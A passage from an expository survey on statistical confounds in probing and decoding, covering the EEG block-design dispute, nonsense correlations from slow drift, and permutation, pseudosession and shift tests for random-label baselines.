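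Smooth curves with linearly separable segments occur in language models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how a model represents the mean of a normal distribution, using nine means between 300 and 700. Linear probes could separate the nine means at every layer, although the representations change smoothly with the mean. Each probe transferred only to nearby values, which indicates that the curve bends. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) finds a continuous representation of time in Llama 2-7b that linearly separates decades. Moving the activations along it changed the years the model gave for famous songs, films and books. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of time, but it doesn't show that the model divides time into decades.

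#### Noise, sample size and regularisation

The polynomial result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a probe will find them in noisy data. If the labels of the ten blocks alternate, the nine-dimensional curve needs weights as large as 9.45, but the score in the middle of the fifth block is only about 0.0000002. Random errors of one ten-millionth in each activation would usually change the score by more than that. If one activation were the wave $\sin(10\pi t)$, however, it alone would classify every block correctly, with a score of 1 or −1 in the middle of each.

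In practice, a probe's accuracy therefore depends on whether the representation contains components that vary as fast as the label and stand out from the noise. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) suggests that slow components are stronger. It shows that the directions of greatest variance in representations of times and places correspond to the slowest waves along those variables. A linear probe on these directions can predict a coordinate such as the year, and its error comes from the missing faster waves. By the same reasoning, a linear probe should predict labels that form long blocks more easily than labels that alternate rapidly.

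Sample size matters because a probe can't place a boundary correctly without training moments on both sides of it. Fitting the training labels is easy when there are more dimensions than moments, and what carries the fit over to the test data is smoothness. Write $f(t) = w \cdot h(t) + b$ for the score of a two-category probe. The Lipschitz bound on the representation gives

$$|f(t) - f(s)| \le \lVert w \rVert\, K\, |t - s|.$$

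If a training moment has a score of at least $m$, every test moment within time $m / (\lVert w \rVert K)$ of it must get the same label. Smaller weights make this interval longer.

Regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights during training, therefore limits the number of label changes a probe can follow but doesn't remove the effect. Each change from a score of $m$ to $-m$ moves the score by $2m$, so a recording of length $T$ can contain at most $\lVert w \rVert K T / 2m$ such changes. A strong penalty rules out labels that change often, but may leave a few long blocks perfectly decodable. Alon and colleagues note that a large margin between categories, a wide gap between their convex hulls, implies good generalisation to new examples. The standard guarantees of this kind assume that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and they don't cover new recordings.

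### Smooth variation with a real property

The label in the ten-block example is meaningless, but a representation can also vary smoothly with something real. Stepurko and Laulainen's November 2026 study of crystals is an example. They used two interatomic potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, which are neural networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They predicted nine properties of 154,875 crystals from the networks' activations. Five of these properties, including the band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can conduct electricity), were not among the networks' training targets.

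They compared several predictors on the same data. One averages the values of the ten nearest training crystals, or takes a majority vote if the property is a category. Another, XGBoost, is much more flexible and combines 300 rounds of decision trees. For numerical properties, the table gives R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. For categories, it gives F1, which penalises both missed and false members of a category and is averaged over the categories.

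| Property and measure | Network | Linear probe | Ten nearest neighbours | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap (R²) | ORB-v3 | 0.769 | 0.839 | 0.890 |
| Band gap (R²) | UMA-S | 0.789 | 0.857 | 0.907 |
| Metal or insulator (F1) | ORB-v3 | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.909 |
| Metal or insulator (F1) | UMA-S | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| Crystal system, 7 classes (F1) | ORB-v3 | 0.510 | 0.621 | 0.622 |
| Crystal system, 7 classes (F1) | UMA-S | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.817 |

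Across two networks and nine properties, nearest neighbours came within 0.06 of XGBoost in every case except the crystal system (the crystal's symmetry class) in UMA-S. XGBoost can pick out the activations that matter, while plain distance counts them all, so a poor nearest-neighbour score doesn't show that the information is missing. For the band gap, nearest neighbours did better than the linear probe, so a property can vary smoothly over a representation without being easy to read with a weighted sum.

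Stepurko and Laulainen then looked for clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without using labels. They compared the clusters with the properties using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of examples belongs together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was below 0.05 for most properties and layers and never above 0.13. The method can find clusters where they exist. On single atoms in the networks' earliest layers, it recovered the chemical elements with an index of 0.99 in ORB-v3 and 0.78 in UMA-S.

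The index can be low even when the clusters are related to the properties, because it penalises a division that is finer than the labels. HDBSCAN found hundreds of clusters and left 60 to 80 per cent of the points outside any of them. If 100 equally large clusters each contained only metals or only insulators, and both were equally common, the index would still be only 0.02. In one layer of UMA-S, band gaps had a typical spread of 0.39 electronvolts within a cluster, compared with 1.51 overall. The low index is therefore good evidence against one region per category, but weak evidence against smaller regions in which the property hardly varies. The property would also hardly vary within any small region along a smooth gradient.

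Nearest-neighbour prediction works both here and in the ten-block example, even without clusters that match the labels. The two cases differ when whole groups go into the test data. Stepurko and Laulainen kept all crystals made of the same elements on one side of the split, and XGBoost's scores fell by at most 0.04, with the score for metals and insulators in ORB-v3 staying at 0.909. They don't report the nearest-neighbour predictor's scores on this split, so we don't know how well it would work on new combinations of elements.

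The networks' representations therefore contain real information about these properties, which the ten blocks lack. Some of this information doesn't come from training, because networks with random weights predicted density almost as well as trained ones. For the band gap, training raised R² by between 0.27 and 0.30.

A representation can carry information about a property without encoding a category. In the study, a crystal counts as a metal if its calculated band gap is exactly zero and as an insulator otherwise. A probe can reproduce this division fairly well from a representation that varies smoothly with the band gap, and it should also be able to separate crystals above one electronvolt from those below. A high score on either division is therefore compatible with a representation that changes continuously across the boundary.

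## Near-perfect decoding from block labels: the EEG dispute

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that they could use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp, to tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Their classifier was right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. They compared this with an earlier result of 29 per cent for 12 kinds of object. Critics soon argued that the classifier had detected when each photograph appeared rather than what it showed, and the two groups were still publishing responses to each other in 2024.

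### One block per category

Six people each saw 2,000 photographs, 50 from each category. The 50 photographs of a category appeared in a 25-second block, half a second each with no pause between them. The screen then went blank for ten seconds before the next category, and people rested after every ten categories. The researchers recorded 128 EEG channels, pooled the data from all six people and trained a recurrent neural network on 440 milliseconds of signal per photograph.

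They used 80 per cent of the photographs for training and the rest for validation and testing. All recordings of one photograph went into the same set, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing individual photographs. But a typical test photograph had about 40 others from its own block in the training data, often including the one shown just before or after it. Each person's recording therefore had the same structure as the ten-block example.

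### The critics' analyses

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed the data that Spampinato's group had released. The original code scored 93.7 per cent on these data, and a linear support vector machine, which is a linear probe with a different training rule, scored 94.0. Li and colleagues then gave the classifiers only one reading per channel, from a random moment while the photograph was on the screen. The recurrent network still scored 92.9 per cent and the linear classifier 90.3. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that relied on it should do much worse with a single reading from an unknown moment. These classifiers did almost as well as before, so they must have used something that was present the whole time the photograph was on the screen.

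Li and colleagues trained classifiers on five people and tested them on the sixth. They couldn't hold out whole blocks within one person, because each person saw each category in only one block. Their five classifiers scored between 2.7 and 3.4 per cent. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because EEG differs so much between people that it can identify individuals. A classifier might read categories well in the people it was trained on and still fail on a new person.

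Their strongest evidence comes from new recordings in which they showed one volunteer the same 2,000 photographs twice, once in blocks by category and once in random order. Both recordings consisted of 40 blocks of 50 photographs, separated by ten-second blanks, so every photograph in the shuffled recording had both a true category and a block number. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the classifiers. The filter in the lower rows keeps only oscillations between 14 and 71 cycles per second (Hz), which removes slow drift.

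| Order of photographs | Label | Filter | Nearest neighbours | Linear support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In blocks | True category | None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Shuffled | True category | None | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Shuffled | Block number | None | 99.8 | 100.0 | 95.4 |
| In blocks | True category | 14–71 Hz | 2.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| Shuffled | True category | 14–71 Hz | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
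| Shuffled | Block number | 14–71 Hz | 2.3 | 2.7 | 47.7 |

The near-perfect scores for block numbers isolate the effect of time. The 50 trials of a block took place within the same half-minute, and most of them are in the training data, so a classifier can match a test trial to its neighbours in time. Knowing what a photograph shows doesn't help to find its block, because each block of the shuffled recording contained a random mixture of categories. Recognising the photograph doesn't help either, because each one appeared only once.

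The scores for true categories in the same recording serve as the control. The voltages and classifiers are the same, and only the labels differ, changing from trial to trial instead of once per block. The linear classifier's accuracy falls from 100 to 2.7 per cent. An unusually clear recording or a very flexible classifier would not produce this drop.

However, the result would be the same if the signal jumped during each blank instead of drifting gradually. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports gradual drift. They left six of the 40 block labels out of training, then tested the classifier on the missing blocks, so it had to choose among the other 34 labels. It assigned 79 per cent of trials in the watermelon recordings, and 78 per cent in recordings of people listening to speech, to a block next to the missing one in time, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. *Handwriting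 decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a dataset where people wrote all repetitions of a letter in one period. Errors were concentrated between neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as f and g, which would also be adjacent in time if people wrote the letters in order.

The experiment shows that time alone is enough for a near-perfect score, but it doesn't rule out that the photographs also contributed in the block recordings.

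Slow voltage changes account for much of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed everything below 5 Hz from the original data, the accuracy of the 2017 network fell from about 93 to 29.7 per cent. In their own shuffled recording, filtering reduced the linear classifier to roughly chance on block numbers but left the convolutional network at 47.7 per cent, probably because fast oscillations also vary in strength over minutes. A network with non-linear units can measure that strength, but a linear classifier uses a weighted sum of voltages, in which peaks and troughs cancel out when their timing varies from trial to trial.

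Spampinato and colleagues had also used their EEG classifier to train an image recognition system, which they presented as vision guided by brain signals. Li and colleagues replaced the brain-derived codes with a random vector for each category, plus noise. On a new set of photographs, the features learned from these random codes gave 95.9 per cent accuracy, against 94.9 for the unmodified outputs of the image network. This result therefore did not require the brain recordings.

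### The original group's reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded that the 2017 study had used unfiltered data and that slow drift had inflated its accuracy. They then filtered the same recordings to keep only oscillations between 55 and 95 Hz. On this band, a newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, and the 2017 network reached 21.8 per cent. They thought activity this fast was unlikely to carry correlations lasting a whole block, and attributed the result to the photographs.

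To check this, they took classifiers trained on EEG recorded while people viewed the photographs and applied them to the blank periods between blocks. They reasoned that a classifier relying on time should label a blank period as the block before or after it. Four networks gave one of those two labels in 3.8 to 9.1 per cent of cases, where chance is 5 per cent. This is some evidence against a strong time effect in the filtered data, but brain activity also changes when the pictures disappear, so the classifiers may fail on blank periods even if they rely on time.

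They also repeated the shuffled experiment with six people and half as many photographs. With block numbers as labels, the same four networks scored at most 11.4 per cent, which the group counts as 9 points above chance. By then, the critics had extended their study to six people for its journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. Their convolutional network averaged 53.3 per cent on filtered data, about 50 points above chance.

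These two figures come from different analyses. Palazzo and colleagues pooled everyone's data, while the critics trained a separate classifier for each person. Pooling should weaken the effect of time, because drift differs between people. For a closer comparison in the reply, Palazzo's group used the critics' convolutional network and nearly the same filter (accuracy in per cent).

| Data and network | Training | Blocks, true categories | Shuffled, block numbers |
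|---|---|---|---|
| Palazzo and colleagues, convolutional network | Each person separately | 33.5 | 19.6 |
| Palazzo and colleagues, convolutional network | Pooled | 26.9 | 15.5 |
| Palazzo and colleagues, EEG-ChannelNet | Pooled | 40.5 | 15.8 |
| Li and colleagues, convolutional network | Each person separately | 53.4 | 53.3 |

So the effect of time in the original group's own data can exceed 10 points, though this is still far below the critics' figure. The exact excess over chance is uncertain because the group subtracts a chance level of 2.5 per cent, but 1,000 photographs in blocks of 50 make only 20 blocks, so guessing the block should score 5 per cent.

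Palazzo and colleagues take the gap between 40.5 and 15.8 per cent as evidence that EEG-ChannelNet recognises the photographs. But the recordings differ in how they were divided into sessions as well as in the order of the photographs. The block recording had four sessions with rests between them, and each session contained ten categories. A classifier that could tell only which session a trial came from would score 10 per cent on the true categories. The shuffled recording was a single session, so a classifier could not use session differences to narrow down the category.

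The group's other objections concern the critics' experiment. The volunteers watched for over 23 minutes with no reported break, whereas attention begins to fade after about eight. An inattentive person's EEG would contain little about the pictures and a lot of drift. As evidence, Palazzo and colleagues cite how far the convolutional network's accuracy exceeded chance on labels unrelated to the pictures: 4.4 percentage points in sessions of about four minutes, 17.1 at 11 minutes, 50.3 at 23 and 61.9 at 28. The trend is suggestive, but the sessions differed in more than length. The two longest came from the other laboratory, the shortest came from the blank-screen test, and the 28-minute session used videos in 12 categories.

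They also argue that rapid shuffled presentation suppresses the signal the classifier needs. Recognising an object takes several hundred milliseconds, so with a new picture every half-second the responses overlap. An inattentive viewer may also never think about the category of the pictures in a shuffled sequence, but almost any viewer will think "dog" after 50 dogs in a row. In their view, a fair test would leave blank intervals of varying length between pictures and have people respond to the pictures.

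### Shuffled trials and repeated runs

Slowing the experiment down can test part of this objection. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) showed one man 40,000 photographs in random order over ten sessions, each for two seconds followed by a one-second blank. Their convolutional network scored 5.1 per cent on the 40 categories and a support vector machine scored 5.0. With so many trials, both were clearly above chance, but three other classifiers, including the 2017 network, were not. They conclude that the EEG signal "encodes a clock", which a classifier can use whenever the category depends on the time since the start. Their runs still lasted 20 minutes, so the experiment addresses the objection about overlapping responses better than the one about fatigue.

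*Confounds in the Data*, a later comment by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues from the same laboratory, separates time from category within one person, which was not possible with the original data. It analyses five people who did the block experiment twice with the categories in the same order. One of them also did it a third time in a different order. Training on one run and testing on another holds out whole blocks while keeping the person the same.

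Between this person's two runs with the same order, nearest neighbours scored 32.9 per cent and the linear support vector machine 27.7. When the order differed, they scored at most 6.7 and 3.3 per cent. The brain and the categories were the same, so most of what carried over between runs was each block's position. The effect varied greatly between people. With the same order, the best classifier scored 42.3 per cent for one and 3.8 for another. Only one person had a run in a different order, so the comparison needs repeating, but it avoids the main weakness of testing on new people.

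On recordings filtered to 14–71 Hz, EEG-ChannelNet scored only 2.1 to 3.4 per cent between runs with the same order. This counts against the claim that filtered block recordings contain much category information, although it doesn't test the 55–95 Hz band, where the network had done best.

Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*, addressed the suggestion that the critics' volunteers had stopped paying attention. They averaged several trials of the same category to reduce noise, using separate trials for the training and test averages. In the 40,000-trial recording, a small network called EEGNet reached 17.5 per cent accuracy on averages of 20 trials. Averaging also gave scores above chance on the six-person shuffled data. Those recordings therefore contained category information, so inattention can't fully explain the earlier failures.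 EEG-ChannelNet stayed at chance on both datasets. In the latest exchange, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024), in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''*, called this evaluation "ineffective and unfair" and said the claims had no basis in cognitive neuroscience.

Both groups now agree that drift inflated the 2017 result, and both have decoded meaningless block numbers above chance. Shuffled recordings have shown that EEG contains some information about what a person is seeing, but much less than the block recordings suggested. It is still unclear how much of the 48.8 per cent accuracy on the filtered original data comes from the photographs. The argument that fast oscillations are unaffected by slow correlations is now hard to defend, because Xu and colleagues decoded block labels with high accuracy in every frequency band they tried. They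 point to earlier findings that the strength of brain oscillations stays correlated for hundreds of seconds. No filter can remove this correlation without also removing responses in the same band. As of 2023, Bharadwaj and colleagues knew of no dataset free of the time confound on which EEG-ChannelNet performed above chance.

Xu and colleagues also found the effect beyond image decoding. They decoded the 40 image labels with 69.8 per cent accuracy from recordings of people who were listening to speech and had seen none of the photographs. They then labelled the watermelon recordings as if they came from an emotion experiment with several blocks for each of four categories. Accuracy was 88.7 per cent with a random split and 24.7 per cent, almost exactly chance, when they held out whole blocks.

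Some newer datasets come with rules against this. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) trains on the first 30 images of each category and tests on the last 20, explicitly to limit the effects of time. If a category's images form a single block, this split leaves few test images close in time to training images, but both sets still contain parts of the same block.

Shuffling the trials doesn't solve the problem if the same pictures recur. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset in which ten people saw 72 pictures from six categories, each 72 times. They found 19 papers that decoded categories from this dataset, 18 of which trained and tested models on responses to the same pictures. Kilgallen and colleagues tested each model on pictures it had been trained on and on new ones, and estimated that the published accuracies were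 too high by 4.46 to 7.42 per cent. When they assigned the pictures to arbitrary categories, the models could decode those too, provided the pictures were familiar. All the responses to one picture share a label, just as all the responses within a block do when labels are assigned by block.

### Nonsense correlations

The same error occurs without a classifier. Two series that both drift slowly are often strongly correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other, which the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris discussed in 2020 under the name "nonsense correlations". The reason is that a slowly drifting series contains far fewer independent observations than readings. For two unrelated series of $n$ readings, the correlation $r$ varies around zero with a variance of approximately

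$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k),$$

where $\rho_x(k)$ and $\rho_y(k)$ are the autocorrelations of the two series at a lag of $k$ readings. If the readings in at least one series are independent, only the term for $k = 0$ remains and the variance is $1/n$, which is what the usual significance test assumes. If both autocorrelations are $0.9^{|k|}$, the sum is

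$$\frac{1 + 0.81}{1 - 0.81} \approx 9.5.$$

A three-hour recording with one reading a minute then has 180 readings, but they carry only as much information as about 19 independent ones. The usual test treats all 180 as independent, so a correlation counts as significant if it is beyond ±0.146. But the standard deviation of $r$ is 0.23, so slightly more than half of unrelated pairs count as significant, instead of 5 per cent.

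Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, demonstrated this on a public dataset of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. He compared each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. The correlation was significant for 70.5 per cent of the neurons. The figure was 68.8 per cent for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, and 4.9 per cent for a series of random numbers.

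The number of neurons tested doesn't explain the result, because 34.7 per cent of them were still significantly correlated with Bitcoin's price after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for running many tests. That correction assumes each test is valid, but here each test gives false alarms far too often. The correlations also aren't independent, since all neurons in a session are compared with the same price curve and many of them drift together. The effective number of comparisons is therefore closer to the number of mice than to the thousands of neurons.

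Meijer also counted spikes in 500 windows of 300 milliseconds, a more typical length in neuroscience, and 60.1 per cent of the neurons still correlated with the Bitcoin price. Removing the slowest price movements, those below 0.3 cycles per hour, greatly reduced the share of significantly correlated neurons, while removing faster movements raised it slightly.

### Tests that keep the drift

Shuffling the prices within a recording to make a baseline still left 41.5 per cent of the neurons significant, because shuffling removes the slow drift that a valid baseline has to share with the real prices.

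The session-permutation test gets such a baseline by correlating a neuron with behaviour from other sessions, which drifts in the same way but can't have influenced the neuron. It then compares the neuron's correlation with behaviour in its own session to this baseline. This assumes that the sessions took place under similar conditions. The test also needs many sessions, because with 20 the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20. Meijer could make many more comparisons because prices are available for any period. He compared each neuron with 1,000 price curves from random times between 2019 and 2020, and the share of significant neurons fell to 5.6 per cent, close to the intended 5.

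He also tried a linear-shift test, which uses only one session. It takes the firing rate from a 50-minute window in the middle of the session and compares it with prices from the same window and from windows shifted earlier or later in one-minute steps. This left 4.2 per cent of the neurons significant. A standard correction for multiple comparisons then removed almost all the remaining false alarms, leaving 0.07 per cent of the neurons significant with session permutation and none with linear shift.

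A pseudosession test is possible if the experimenter generated the variable at random. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains the test with an experiment in which a stimulus appears to the left or right of a mouse. The probability of each side changes about every 100 trials, which divides the session into blocks. Suppose the left is more likely in the first block, and the electrode loses a neuron when that block ends. An ordinary test would indicate that the neuron's activity depends strongly on the block, although the recorded activity stopped for a technical reason.

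To run the test, researchers first choose a statistic $T(X, Y)$ for the block sequence $X$ and the neural data $Y$, such as the accuracy with which a probe decodes the block. They then generate, say, 999 new sequences $X'_i$ with the same random procedure that produced the real one. These are the pseudosessions. The neural data stay as they are, and the researchers repeat the whole analysis for each new sequence. The p-value is

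$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T(X'_i, Y) \ge T(X, Y)\}}{1000}.$$

If the neural activity is unrelated to the blocks, the real sequence is one more random draw, and its score has at most a 5 per cent chance of being among the top 50 of the 1,000. This is true however slowly the blocks and the activity change, so the test controls the false-positive rate. Meijer couldn't apply it to cryptocurrency, because prices don't come from a known random procedure.

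The test also shows the flaw in the 2017 EEG design, which gave each category only one block. If the experimenters had drawn the order of the 40 categories at random for one person, a pseudosession would be another random order, which would only relabel the blocks. A classifier retrained with the new labels would be as accurate as before, apart from chance variation in training. Even 100 per cent accuracy would then be an ordinary result, and the test would give no evidence that the photographs mattered. If each person had two runs with separately drawn orders, a classifier trained on one run and tested on the other would do well only when the labels matched across runs, so the test could detect a real response to the categories.

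## Random-label baselines and what each shuffle tests

The pseudosession test compares a real score with the scores that the same analysis gets on random labels. Studies of artificial networks often use a simpler comparison, in which a probe retrained on shuffled labels is expected to fail. The conclusion we can draw from that failure depends on how the labels were shuffled.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

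The comparison has to use held-out data, because on its training data a linear probe can often fit random labels as well as real ones. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings it can fit. Take $p$ points in $n$ dimensions and two categories, which gives $2^p$ possible labellings. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, state Cover's theorem for flat boundaries through the origin, which can produce

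$$C_{n,p} = 2\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{j}$$

of these labellings. The points must be in general position, which means that any $n$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The probe's constant counts as an extra dimension, so a probe on $d$ activations has $n = d + 1$.

We can prove the formula by adding the points one at a time. Every labelling of the first $p$ points extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some boundary through the new point produces it, which is true of $C_{n-1,p}$ labellings. So $C_{n,p+1} = C_{n,p} + C_{n-1,p}$, and the formula follows.

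If $p \le n$, the sum contains every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{p-1}$, so the probe can fit all $2^p$ labellings. At $p = 2n$ it can fit exactly half. For 100 points, the share rises steeply with the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions $n$ | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 60 | 97.8% |
| 100 or more | 100% |

A layer with 8,192 activations therefore lets a probe fit any labelling of 100 examples, or of as many as 8,193, if they are in general position. This is a weak condition that random noise satisfies. It fails when two examples with different labels have identical vectors, or when the points lie in only a few dimensions. In the second case, the smaller number of dimensions sets the limit.

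Theory alone can't replace held-out data here. Pastore and colleagues quote a standard bound on how far the true error rate can exceed the error rate on the training examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the difference is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\ln N + \ln(2/\delta))}{p}},$$

where $N$ is the average number of labellings that the probe can fit on $2p$ examples. For 100 examples in 8,192 dimensions, $N = 2^{200}$. At 95 per cent confidence the bound comes to 3.4, which is useless for a difference that can't exceed 1.

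### Shuffling example by example

The ordinary baseline randomly reassigns the existing labels to the examples, trains a new probe and measures its held-out accuracy. Huq, Child and colleagues (*Knowing Before Answering*, 2026) used it on probes that predict whether the documents given to a language model answer a question, fail to answer it or contradict each other. Across the models they tested, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332 over 13 models (standard deviation 0.013), close to the 0.333 expected from guessing. They conclude that the probe depends on meaningful labels and doesn't simply separate arbitrary classes.

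The design of their dataset supports this better than the shuffle does. Each of 2,391 questions appears three times, once with each label, and all three versions are on the same side of the split, so recognising a question doesn't help predict the label. A classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.356. The shuffle also can't show what the probe detects. Every contradictory example contains two nearly identical documents with different answers, so the probe may respond to the repetition.

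A single shuffle gives only one random score, so a permutation test repeats the shuffle many times to measure how much these scores vary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) needed this test because it had only 100 examples, with 8,192 activations each. The examples were requests with a mildly objectionable framing, and Llama 3.3 70B had answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. The probe predicted whether the model would ask one from its state just before the reply, and its balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866. For each layer, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole procedure after each shuffle, including the choice of regularisation. From layer 16 onwards, the probe scored higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, so $p = 1/201 \approx 0.005$, the smallest value that 200 shuffles allow.

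Shuffling single examples is appropriate here because the requests are separate and have no order in time. The test shows that the activations predict the behaviour, but part of that information is already in the wording of the requests. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had written none of the replies reached 0.72, and its margin over chance was 60 per cent of the larger model's.

### Why a drifting representation passes

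In the recording with ten meaningless block labels, nearest-neighbour prediction was right about 99 per cent of the time. If we shuffle the labels moment by moment, accuracy falls to 10 per cent. The 89-point gap arises because the shuffle removes the long runs of equal labels, which were enough for accurate prediction, as with the EEG block numbers. The gap isn't evidence of category information, since the original labels were random too.

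More data makes the problem worse. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves this for a permutation test of whether two series are related. In a random walk, each value equals the last one plus a random step. The paper measures the relation between two walks by distance correlation, which compares the distances between readings in one series with the corresponding distances in the other. For two random variables, distance correlation is zero only if they are independent. Yet for independent walks it averaged 0.51 with 50 readings and 0.50 with 5,000, while for the random steps themselves it fell from 0.24 to 0.025.

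Let $T$ be the squared distance covariance, the numerator of the measure, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average distances between readings in the two series. Averaged over all shuffles of $n$ readings, the numerator is exactly $\bar a\,\bar b/(n-1)$. A quantity that is never negative can reach $k$ times its average at most $1/k$ of the time, so the p-value satisfies

$$p \le \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{(n-1)\,T}.$$

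For random walks, $T$ doesn't shrink relative to $\bar a\,\bar b$ as the series get longer. If $T$ is 0.15 times that product, $p$ is at most 0.067 with 100 readings and 0.007 with 1,000. As the length goes to infinity, the test classifies almost every pair of independent walks as related.

The calculation is correct, but the null hypothesis is broader than researchers may think. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011), a paper on nerve-cell recordings, notes that a trial shuffle tests the assumption of independence together with the assumption that the trials are independent draws from one distribution. If the recording drifts, the second assumption is false, so a significant result may have nothing to do with what the labels mean.

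In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in EEG recordings of 121 people listening to a story. They reconstructed features of the speech, such as its changing loudness, from the EEG and correlated each reconstruction with the real feature. Shuffling the feature's time points turned a slow curve into rapid noise, which hardly correlates with any smooth reconstruction. The shuffled correlations therefore clustered too tightly around zero, so chance results looked significant too often.

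### What a shuffle has to preserve

A shuffle should preserve every structure except the one under test. Harris and Miller (2023) make this rule precise in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, extending the idea of the pseudosession test. Let $X$ be all the data and $S(X)$ the part the test holds fixed. The researcher redraws the rest from $P[X \mid S(X)]$, the distribution the null hypothesis implies.

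Harris and Miller give the example of a task in which a subject gets a reward for pressing a button after a light appears. The light comes on once the subject has stopped pressing for a random interval. A subject who can't see the light can still learn good timing from the rewards, so the times of lights and presses are related even if the subject doesn't use the light. A full shuffle would test whether those times are unrelated, not whether the subject uses the light. Harris and Miller instead keep every press and reward and redraw each interval only within the range that would have led to the same rewards. In 1,000 simulations of each strategy, their test was significant 48 and 45 times for two strategies that ignored the light, close to the intended 50, and 997 times for one that used it.

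For a probe on a recording with blocks, a random-label baseline keeps the representations and block boundaries fixed and gives each block one random label. The new labels are as easy to predict from smoothness as the old ones.

The number of blocks limits how small this test's p-value can be. If two categories have two blocks each, there are only three ways to divide the four blocks into pairs, since swapping the category names changes nothing, so even a perfect score can't give a p-value below 1/3. With five blocks each, there are 126 ways to divide them, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008.

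When labels have no clear blocks, researchers can cut the series into pieces and shuffle their order. *infomeasure-rs* (2026), a software library for measuring statistical dependence, offers this method and recommends choosing the length of the pieces according to how long the series stays correlated with itself. If the pieces are too short, the original problem returns. For example, if we cut the ten block labels into pieces of ten moments, the shuffled series has about 90 label changes instead of nine, and the error rate rises from about 0.9 to 9 per cent. The probe would then predict the original labels more accurately than the shuffled ones, although both are meaningless.

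The linear-shift test that Meijer used on neurons also keeps the runs of labels intact. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a version that works for categories. It shifts one series by up to $N$ steps in either direction, and the result is significant at level $\alpha$ if the unshifted score is among the top $\alpha(N+1)$ of the $2N+1$ scores. With $N = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, that means the top five of 199. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) points out that time-shifting methods are ordinary permutation tests restricted to the few permutations that preserve the order in time.

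Small shifts barely change a slow series, so they don't give independent comparisons. Geirnaert and colleagues studied a loudness curve that stays correlated with itself for about 2.5 seconds in either direction, so 100 independent shifts would require a recording of at least 4.25 minutes. They prefer to pair each reconstruction with a real excerpt from another part of the story. Even this fails if the signal is slow enough, as blood flow measurements can be.

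#### Exchanging whole label series

Session permutation has a counterpart for text in which every word has a label. Researchers can give each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in their original order. This preserves how labels follow one another and depend on position, but breaks their link with the words.

Two tasks in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) show when this matters. In one, a network reads a string of brackets, and the label at each point is the number of brackets still open. The label goes up or down by one at every step, so it is odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number. A probe that could read only position would still rule out half the possible answers. Exchanging label series preserves this relation between position and label, but an example-wise shuffle destroys it, which makes the real score look better by comparison.

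In the other task, the network reads zeros and ones, and the label is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If the digits are random, each label is equally likely to be odd or even, regardless of its position or the labels before it. The labels have no structure for a shuffle to preserve, so both shuffles give the same baseline.

### Position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls for a label that depends on position. They had language models reason step by step and saved the hidden states at every token (a word or piece of a word). They then copied each state into a second run, where the same model had to answer the question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was now correct and "failed" otherwise. They tested whether linear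 probes could predict this label on new questions.

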